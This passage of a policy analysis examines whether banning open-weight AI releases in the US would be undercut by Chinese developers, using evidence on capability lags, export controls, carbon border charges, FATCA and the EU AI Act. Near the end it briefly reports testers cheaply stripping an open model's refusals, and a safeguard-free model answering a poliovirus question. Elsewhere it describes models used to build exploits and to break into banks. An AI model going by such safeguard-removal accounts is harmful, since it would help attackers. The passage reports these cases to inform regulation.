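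Tighter control over existing companies can also push new ones to start elsewhere. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that start-ups founded in China dropped plans to move after the Manus decision. But Gordon expects some founders to set up abroad from the start now, before they have anything in China for the government to control. In June, Lim and Loo (2026) interviewed entrepreneurs and advisers for *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*. Most were relaxed about the new rules, which they expected to slow some deals but not to stop Chinese companies from expanding through Singapore. Several of them earn their living from such expansion, which may have made them optimistic.

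### Threats and actual moves

AI companies have warned of departures over safety rules more often than they have been seen to move. In 2023 OpenAI talked about leaving the European Union, but that meant withdrawing a service rather than moving development, and the company took the remark back within days. In August 2024 it warned that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed that bill, but a narrower safety law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, though SB 53 gives them little reason to leave, since it mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

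Some companies have withheld products. In 2024, Meta kept its new models that could process images out of the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation there. It continued developing them in the United States, so it withdrew from a market but did not relocate.

Neither the Bitcoin miners nor Manus moved because of an AI safety rule, and research on the EU AI Act doesn't document such a move either. Yew and colleagues looked for legal ways around the Act, and in June 2025 they reported "little documentation" of firms using any. They therefore drew most of their examples from other industries, and in several of these the firm changed its product instead of its location. Chrysler, for instance, designed one of its 2001 models so that American regulators would class it as a light truck, a category with easier environmental requirements. An AI developer could similarly train a model just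 below a computing threshold or present a release as scientific research.

China is a more direct test of whether developers tolerate review before release. China requires a security assessment and a filing before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser reasonably conclude that such review can coexist with a fast-moving industry. But the Chinese case provides little evidence about relocation, because the requirement applies to services for the Chinese public, and a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters.

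The lack of a known case of an AI developer relocating is only weak evidence that developers would stay. The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026, and a ban on publication would give open-weight companies a much stronger reason to move than a duty to write reports. Relocation can also take years, as it did when Swedish share trading shifted to London. A list of departures would also miss founders who anticipate a licensing bill and register their new companies abroad from the start.

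## Whether foreign developers would publish equivalent weights anyway

Even if every American developer stayed in the country and obeyed a ban on publishing weights, foreign developers could make the ban ineffective by publishing the weights of equally good models. How soon they would do so depends on how far they trail the best American models, how much of their progress comes from those models, and what their governments allow. Most of the likely publishers are Chinese, and since October 2026 the Chinese government has required companies to register before they export certain AI technologies.

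### The gap between open and closed models

Until 2024, the leading open-weight models were mostly American or French. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) listed 18 key releases between February 2023 and August 2026. Chinese developers made two of the first eight and all of the last ten except OpenAI's gpt-oss.

In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared it with its rivals on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that makes scores for older and newer models comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323.

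Raschka used these scores to measure how many days each open model lagged behind closed models. He counted from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's level. The lag had been 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

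An open model's measured lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days, although neither model had changed. The 64-day lag when Kimi's weights came out is a better measure of release delay, because the wait for open weights at that level of capability ended then.

The research group Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*) and the browser maker Mozilla (*The state of open source AI*, 2026) have also measured the gap, using different tests. An undated post on the LessWrong forum, *How far behind are open models?*, combined 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

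| Test | Period | How far open models trailed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Epoch's index of general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Epoch's index of hacking skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
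| 9 public benchmarks | undated | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| 8 private benchmarks | undated | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between the last two rows is a reason to distrust the shortest estimates. Developers can tune a model to public test questions, sometimes unintentionally, but they have much less chance to do so when the questions are secret. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, an index built largely from public tests will make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

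The gap may also be closing, though the evidence is mixed. Mozilla based its estimate of a 4.4-month lag on data from METR, an independent evaluator that measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could, but the length of task that models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Epoch's average lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

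Epoch's lag of six to seven months is near the top of the range that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated for hacking, the capability that worries regulators most. People without access to a data centre have to wait longer. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### What an American rule would delay

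These lags are not themselves the delay that an American rule would cause, because few American developers publish at the frontier.

A rule that stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo on 1 December would not have delayed access to that level of general capability, because Moonshot had published a higher-scoring model 27 days earlier. Amazon would have lost its release, and American companies, some of which already build on Chinese models, would have lost a domestic alternative.

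Suppose Anthropic had planned to publish the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 when it launched the model at the start of September, and a rule had prevented it. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the same score 64 days later, so the rule would have delayed the release of equivalent weights by about two months. The delay would probably have been longer for hacking skills, where open models trail by more. Anthropic sells access to its leading models and had no such plan, but the example gives a sense of the most a rule could achieve at present. The delay would be about a month shorter if the rule stopped an American developer that publishes comparable weights a month after the best closed models launch, and there would be no delay if that developer publishes as late as the leading Chinese laboratory does.

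American companies' decisions to keep their best models private therefore already have most of the effect a ban would have. A ban would have a further effect only when an American developer was about to publish weights better than any available from abroad. That could happen more often if companies such as Reflection AI succeed, or if large laboratories return to open release. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that one major American laboratory had just returned to open release, and that Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

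A regulator would also have to forecast the foreign release, which is easier when many developers might publish. In one week of April 2026, three Chinese companies released the three leading open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro 54 points each and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52, compared with 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the leading closed model. If Moonshot had released nothing that month, Xiaomi would still have released an equally good model by this measure, and the delay would have ended at almost the same time.

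### The June 2026 order and GLM-5.2

In June 2026, a US order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw two models for everyone, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. Some commentators have treated this as proof that restrictions backfire.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, a site on law and national security, the department regularly sends such letters to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China, but none had been this broad. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any export or transfer of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

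The department ended the requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a government evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them.

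The unsigned news item *US Locks Down Its Best AI; China Opens Its Own* linked the American lockdown to the Chinese release and described American containment as "an accelerant for Chinese self-reliance". It dates the release to 13 June, Beijing time.

Z.ai almost certainly did not build the model in response to the order. The same news item puts the order at 5:21 p.m. US Eastern time, which was 5:21 a.m. on 13 June in Beijing. That left Z.ai less than 19 hours before the day ended, and training and testing a model of this kind takes weeks or months. Lambert's timeline also shows that Z.ai released GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.3 in August, both with open weights, so a new open model in June fit its usual practice.

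Z.ai may have brought the release forward by a few days, or rewritten its advertising to appeal to customers who had just lost access to Claude. A single coincidence can't settle that either. Settling it would take evidence from inside the company that it changed the date, or several such orders, each followed by a release earlier than the laboratory's usual schedule would suggest.

GLM-5.2 did not match the models Anthropic had withdrawn. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that tracks the gap, put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3.4 months behind the best closed models. The order also covered only hosted models, so it did not delay any planned open release.

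The order could still have had slower effects. If the loss of trust increased demand for downloadable models, Chinese laboratories would have more reason to keep publishing. That would be leakage, but it would appear over many months, during which many other factors also affected what those laboratories released.

### How much foreign developers depend on American models

Foreign releases might slow if American models became harder to access. One way for a developer to catch up is distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can spare it some of the work of figuring out how to produce good answers.

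On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

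The more important disagreement for release delay is over how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. Reuters cited an unnamed American official as saying Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency it was one of several factors. All three sources have an obvious reason to favour their own account, and neither side has published a measurement that would settle the question.

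The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a little indirect evidence about how much Moonshot relies on distillation, or training on another model's answers. Moonshot first offered the model on 23 October, about 52 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it equalled. That is long enough to collect a rival's answers and use them late in training, but probably too short to build a whole model around them. If Moonshot did rely heavily on distillation, it would have had to distil older American models first and find the remaining improvement itself. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, attributed the earlier Kimi K3 to Moonshot's skill in "scaling the known areas", such as data, algorithms and architecture. That judgement rests largely on what Moonshot published about its own model, so it can't rule out distillation either.

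If the American official is right, cutting off access to American models would slow Chinese developers considerably, a case of negative leakage. For example, if the cutoff had doubled Moonshot's lag from 64 to 128 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would have appeared in early January 2027 instead of early November 2026. A ban on publishing Ergo, which would have caused no delay with the actual lag, would then have delayed the release of weights at that level by about five weeks, provided no other foreign developer reached it first. If distillation is only one of several factors, the extra delay would be smaller and might disappear.

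A ban that covers only the publication of weights would barely affect distillation, because American companies would still sell access to hosted models, and foreign developers could train their own models on the outputs. Published weights are more useful for distillation, because anyone who has them can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, and no company can limit the number of questions. However, Chinese laboratories now publish the weights of stronger models than American laboratories do, so they would lose little if American developers stopped publishing.

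To slow distillation, a government would also have to restrict hosted access by checking who customers are, blocking suspicious patterns of questions or excluding some countries. The June order excluded countries on the largest possible scale, but 18 days was too short to reveal any effect on Chinese training. American companies would also lose paying customers under such restrictions, which would give them a stronger reason to move abroad.

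### China's controls on exporting AI

Chinese laboratories can keep publishing weights only as long as their government allows it. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) says 23 of these are AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

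A large model would be restricted if it passed the threshold for training computation, size or world ranking. Rong (荣) found that several well-known Chinese models would be affected. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the size limit of two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but it would be restricted because it ranks among the world's top ten.

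The ranking test has no fixed technical level. A model could drop out of the top ten because other developers released better ones, and its position also depends on which ranking the ministries use. According to Interconnects, Kimi K3 came second on one index and third on another when Moonshot announced it.

For open weights, the exemptions matter more than the thresholds. The exemption for technology that is already public protects existing downloads of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it doesn't cover ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has not released. For future open-source releases, a commerce ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences, which would let developers export almost as soon as they apply.

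The controls would make it easier to publish a model to the entire world than to give a private copy to a single foreign customer. A Chinese company could, however, get an automatic licence to install a restricted model abroad on its own cloud's servers, and it would need no licence to serve foreigners through a website, app or API. These rules suit a government that wants foreigners to use Chinese models while Chinese companies keep ownership of the unpublished ones, but they make little sense as a way to contain dangerous capabilities.

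Since 16 October, before the controls take effect, companies have had to register before exporting a listed technology, including by licensing it for foreign use. They have to judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The form asks for the recipient, the destination and the expected price, which suits an ordinary sale better than a free public download. The comment period ended on 15 November. The announcement set no date for the final list, and the registration requirement stays in force until that list takes effect.

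On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. These steps took at most six days from the announcement. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) pointed out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open a new market. The account's links to the state give it reason to make the process sound easy, but Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November also suggests that the new requirement has barely slowed open releases.

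Even so, the procedure gives Beijing a way to stop releases. Officials can learn of a release before the weights go online, and they could replace an automatic licence with a discretionary one. This weakens any forecast that treats Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba as separate sources of supply. Their technical failures are mostly independent, so one laboratory can fill the gap when another is late, but a change of policy in Beijing would affect all of them at once. An American restriction that would otherwise delay a capability by two months might then delay it by much longer.

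The draft already contains something close to a safety rule. It would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and it would restrict AI technology that helps find security flaws. The spokesperson said hostile groups could use such tools to threaten critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that is good at writing malicious code would count as a prohibited technology. If it did, the automatic licence for open-source releases would presumably not help, because companies cannot export prohibited technologies.

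### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a substitute

A foreign model can match an American one in general ability but not at the tasks that worry regulators. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

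The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over the previous model. The version of Kimi K3.1 Pro available for download in November was still a far better hacking tool than Moonshot had offered before, though worse than the one it could have published.

If an American developer had wanted to publish a model that scored 90.5% on the same test, Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have ended the delay for that level of hacking skill, though it might have for writing or mathematics. It is hard to tell how long this difference would last. Removing material from the training data is probably harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the model never learns some of what an attacker needs. But an attacker with suitable material and enough computing power could still try to teach the model those things through fine-tuning.

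Moonshot made this change a week after the Chinese government proposed its ban on exporting malicious-code technology. A week is probably too short for the proposal to have prompted the change, but the government had been consulting leading companies on a draft for months, so Moonshot may have known about it in advance. Whatever its reason, Moonshot chose to make the change and could decide differently next time.

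Its caution also doesn't affect models from other laboratories. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, published in August, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skills in October. Epoch researchers tested it on security fixes for Firefox that the browser's developers had made public but not yet delivered to users. Attackers can use such fixes to find the flaws. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. An American restriction could still delay access to more advanced hacking skills by some months, but anyone able to run GLM-5.3 already has the ability to turn public fixes into attacks.

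## Rules on market access, and what they can do about a downloadable file

American law can't stop Z.ai from uploading a model in Beijing, but it can bind the American website that hosts the file, the American company that builds a product on it and the American firms that supply Z.ai's chips. Market-access tools are rules that apply to whatever people sell or use in a market, wherever it comes from. Britain's stamp duty on shares is one example. Governments have also used such tools to charge for carbon at the border and to make foreign banks follow domestic rules.

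### Charging for carbon at the border

Making a tonne of steel from iron ore in a blast furnace releases roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide. If European steelmakers pay €80 for each tonne they emit, a producer in a country with no carbon price saves €160 on every tonne of steel. A border carbon charge makes the importer pay that amount when the steel arrives in Europe:

gain from producing abroad = (2 × €80 saved) − (2 × €80 charged at the border) = €0

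The importer can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid. If the country of origin charges €20, the border charge falls to 2 × €60, or €120, and the total is still €160.

This works only for steel that Europeans buy. A plant abroad pays nothing on steel it sells outside Europe, so a European company that exports most of its output still has a reason to move.

Nearly all estimates of how well such charges work come from models. Chen and colleagues compared forecasts from 25 studies and found that leakage rates were 7.85 percentage points lower when the model included a border charge. That would reduce the average forecast from about 27% to about 19%. So much leakage remains partly because a charge on imports doesn't stop world fuel prices from falling when Europe burns less.

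The main alternative is an output-based subsidy, which gives a firm money or free permits in proportion to how much it produces at home. A firm that moves production abroad loses the support. In the same comparison, these subsidies lowered leakage by 6.54 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only about 11% of the forecasts included such a subsidy, so the weak result may be due more to limited data than to the policy itself.

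A border charge can also look more effective than it is. California has required electricity importers to hold permits since 2013. A model by Caron, Rausch and Winchester put the state's leakage rate at 45% without that requirement and 9% with it, provided that the state could also prevent "resource shuffling", in which a supplier sends California the clean power it was already producing and sells its coal power elsewhere. The supplier's sales to California become cleaner on paper, but its total emissions stay the same. A foreign steelmaker could do the same by sending Europe the output of its cleanest plant.

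The EU's border charge has applied to steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity since 1 January 2026, but it has produced almost no evidence about leakage yet. Importers won't start buying certificates for 2026 imports until February 2027. The EU is also phasing the charge in as it withdraws free permits from its own factories, and the full charge will apply only from 2034. For 2026, the importer of a tonne of steel that is as clean as the EU's benchmark owes about 2.5% of the full charge, or €4 in the example above. The charge is higher for dirtier steel. Importers also had a reason to stock up before January, which makes early trade figures hard to interpret.

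Some governments reacted before the EU charge began. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for its own carbon market. The prospect of the charge was one motive, although it is hard to know whether Turkey would have acted without it.

### Foreign banks that need the American market

Large foreign banks used to run their American subsidiaries with little capital in the United States, relying on the strength of the parent company. When Congress tightened the capital rules in 2010, Barclays and Deutsche Bank reorganised their American businesses so that the new requirement did not apply. The Federal Reserve responded with a rule that took effect in July 2016. A foreign bank with at least $50 billion of assets in American subsidiaries must now put those subsidiaries under a single American holding company, which has to meet much the same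 capital rules as an American bank.

After that, a bank no longer benefited from having its head office in a country with laxer rules. But the Federal Reserve left branches out of the holding company, and some foreign banks shrank their subsidiaries by moving business to their American branches or out of the country. British regulators had left a similar gap by setting capital requirements for subsidiaries but not for foreign branches.

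The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), also from 2010, requires even banks with no office in the United States to identify their American customers and report the accounts to the US tax authority. A bank that refuses loses 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States, such as interest and dividends. Congress has no direct authority over a bank in Zurich, but nearly every international bank holds American securities, for itself or for its clients. More than 100 governments made agreements with Washington that allowed their banks to comply.

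De Simone, Lester and Markle measured the results of FATCA in 2020. Some Americans had been hiding money in tax havens and investing it back in the United States as if they were foreigners. After FATCA took effect, investment in American shares from tax havens fell by between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion on average. Investment from accounts in the havens to all countries fell by between $57 billion and $78 billion.

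Some of that money stayed hidden from the tax authority. The same researchers found that Americans bought more foreign houses and works of art, which banks do not report under FATCA, and that more of them gave up their citizenship. Other governments adopted a similar system, the Common Reporting Standard, but the United States did not join. Casi, Spengel and Stage found in 2020 that deposits held in havens by residents of other countries fell by 11.5% when the standard was adopted, and saw signs that some of the money had gone to the United States.

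FATCA shows that a country can change how foreign firms behave without their governments' permission, if it controls something those firms need. For an AI developer, that could be customers, investors or chips. A developer that publishes weights for free depends less on foreign customers than a bank does on American securities, but it still needs funding and chips to train its next model.

### Where a download can be stopped

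A market-access rule could cancel much of the gain from moving abroad for a developer that wants to sell to Americans, as the border charge does for a steelmaker. Suppose an American company moved to London to publish a model that failed a safety review at home. If the United States barred its own businesses from using the model, the company could publish it but would lose its largest market. A Chinese laboratory that publishes for prestige or to win users elsewhere would lose less, so the rule would have to work through the companies that provide its models to American users.

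Most people download weights from Hugging Face, an American company. A government could order it to remove a model, and the order would take effect within hours. People could still get the file from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, or from a file-sharing network like the one that carried Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

Cloud providers are a stronger control point, because the largest models need far more computing power than most users own. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta and colleagues, lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can run Chinese models for their customers. Competition between these hosts pushes the price of using the models towards the cost of computing. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's lead in chips and cloud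 services therefore helps its Chinese competitors spread.

If a government banned cloud companies from offering a particular model, it could check compliance just by reading their price lists. It would be much harder to stop a customer from renting chips and loading the weights privately, because the provider would have to inspect what its customers run, and many customers pay for the assurance that it won't.

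Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Several signatories would have had to enforce such restrictions or would have lost business because of them.

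App stores give a government control over a developer's app but not over its weights. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app removed from local app stores. The app returned about two months later. Meanwhile, anyone in the country could download DeepSeek's weights or use them through another company's service.

### American businesses and government contractors

The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their two Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November and compared the models' spread to that of Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove.

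The companies that investigators examined used the models heavily. Airbnb used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to run an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb and DoorDash both told investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A government that tried to find such users by tracking payments would miss both companies.

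DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but it could replace most of the others almost immediately. The chairmen cited the six months as evidence of dependence. The rest of DoorDash's answer suggests that a ban on business use would be fairly easy to obey, at least for a company with a good alternative.

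Many companies have no American alternative at the same price. The highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees had seen, behind six Chinese models, and Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The chairmen want the government to support American open-weight models. To the same end, the Manhattan Institute paper proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

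Even a cooperative company may not know which models it uses. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot but sold it under its own name. The public learned this only because an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. The chairmen therefore proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. This is one of 12 recommendations, which also include a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

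The government has already started with its own systems. A Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July and published in October 2026, requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reported that the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. It exempts national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. Rep. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) that his No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to all models from foreign adversaries.

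Under a 2020 interim rule on the US government's govinfo site, orders of this kind bind private companies only as contractors or subcontractors of a federal agency. A contractor has to comply or lose the contract, but Airbnb could keep using Qwen for its customer service.

### The private copy

None of these measures affects someone who already has the weights and a machine to run them on. How much that matters depends on the harm the government wants to prevent.

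| Harm | What it requires | Likely effect of barring hosts and businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in commercial software | Many companies using the model | Large |
| Dependence on a foreign supplier | Many companies using the model | Large |
| Fraud by people with little skill | A model that is easy to find and run | Moderate |
| A break-in by a skilled attacker | One copy and enough computing power | Small |
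| Help with making a biological weapon | One copy, plus materials and laboratory skill | Small |

The House chairmen worried about the cases at both ends of this table. Researchers they cited found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Each company that stops using such a model is no longer exposed to that problem, so a rule can reduce the amount of insecure code even if it doesn't reach everyone.

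A single copy that escapes a ban can be enough for a malicious user to do harm. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports that the chairmen cited, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban on commercial use would not have applied to any of this unless the attacker rented American servers.

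Safeguards in the published model add little protection. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model on dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and got an answer. That doesn't show that the instructions would have worked. Making a virus also takes materials and skill, so controls on those may be more useful than controls on the file.

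A ban on hosting would probably do most to deter the many people who would use a free model to commit fraud or harass somebody but wouldn't search for an illegal copy and rent servers abroad to run it.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU has the broadest market-access law for AI models. Its AI Act counts offering a model for download as placing it on the market, so a Chinese laboratory that publishes weights for Europeans can have duties under the Act even if it has no office or paying customers in Europe.

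Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from preparing certain technical documents and from appointing a representative in the EU. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that make companies above a certain size negotiate separate terms. Some Chinese developers have recently added such terms for large commercial users, according to the House chairmen. Those developers would seem to lose the exemption.

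The relief also doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER bill, and the Commission can add models trained with less computation because of their capabilities. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not it publishes the weights. An open-weight developer has to do almost all of this work before the upload, because it can't correct other people's copies afterwards.

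The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or require its withdrawal or recall. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers work well for a hosted model, because the developer can switch off access in Europe, but much less well for published weights. A manufacturer can recall a faulty product because buyers can send it back, but someone who returns a file still has a copy. The Commission's guidelines also treat the laboratory that uploads a model, rather than the site that hosts it, as the responsible provider, so the main target of an order could be a company in Hangzhou with no assets in Europe to seize. Fines should deter Alibaba, which does business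 in Europe, more than a start-up that only publishes files.

Developers can respond to such rules by excluding a region from their licences. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, published several of its Hunyuan models under a licence that does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Law-abiding European companies can't use those models, but the licence creates no technical barrier to downloading them in Berlin. If many laboratories did the same, European businesses would lose access to some useful models because of EU law, while malicious users would be largely unaffected.

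The Act is likely to work best on developers that earn money in Europe or hope to. They can meet its requirements once and release the same weights everywhere, because a separate European version would be pointless if Europeans could download the version released elsewhere. People outside the EU would then get the safer model too. The carbon charge lacks this advantage because a steelmaker can easily send its clean steel to Europe and its dirty steel elsewhere.

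### Could a ban be enforced?

The American government has less formal power over open weights than the Commission does. Its voluntary safety reviews cover leading hosted models but apparently not open ones. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks banning open models as a category would be a terrible idea. He wants the government to review them like any other models and ban the ones that fail, wherever they come from.

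He argues that such a ban is enforceable because users would need services that are subject to American law. To run a banned model, they would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or use the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Some people would get around the ban, as some get around laws on guns and copyright, but governments don't usually repeal a law because criminals break it. Respectable companies would avoid a model that was available only alongside stolen credit cards and malware.

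A ban could not retrieve a model that had already been released, but it could affect later releases. Chinese laboratories publish partly to build acceptance abroad, as a product director at Z.ai told the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025. If a model that failed an American review couldn't win American users, its developer might work harder to pass, or keep the most dangerous version private.

The best argument against enforcement starts with how fast copies spread. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. These would include defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models partly for this reason.

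Inspectors would also have trouble recognising a banned model. A file's digital fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single weight, and a company can fine-tune a model and rename it, as Anysphere legally did with Moonshot's. Comparing how two models behave can reveal that they are related, but someone has to suspect a link first. Companies could also run the model on servers outside the United States. MacCarthy concedes that facilities, companies and customers outside US jurisdiction are the real difficulty, and he thinks the answer is to cooperate with other countries, especially China.

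American courts might not allow a ban. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. If they do, a government that requires permission before publication would have to meet one of the hardest tests in American law. Vagle recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech from the start.

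The United States has tried something similar once, with software that people used to launder cryptocurrency. In August 2022, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of programs that mixed users' funds to hide where they came from. The website GitHub removed the code, and within weeks a computer science professor had put a copy back online for teaching. Use of the programs fell sharply but did not stop, because they ran on a network that nobody could switch off. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the core programs, since nobody owned them. Much as MacCarthy would predict, pressure on intermediaries drove away most ordinary users, but people with the strongest reasons to stay could still use the software.

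On this evidence, the United States could probably make most large American companies stop using a named model within months, if the courts allowed it, but could not keep the model from a capable attacker. Banning the use of foreign weights once they are public does not lengthen the release delay, which has already ended. To lengthen it, a government has to influence the developer before the upload.

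### Pressure on the developer

American officials have threatened to use the Commerce Department's Entity List more often than any other measure. American suppliers need a licence to sell to a company on the list, and licences are hard to get. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The administration had not listed them by June 2026, because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing.

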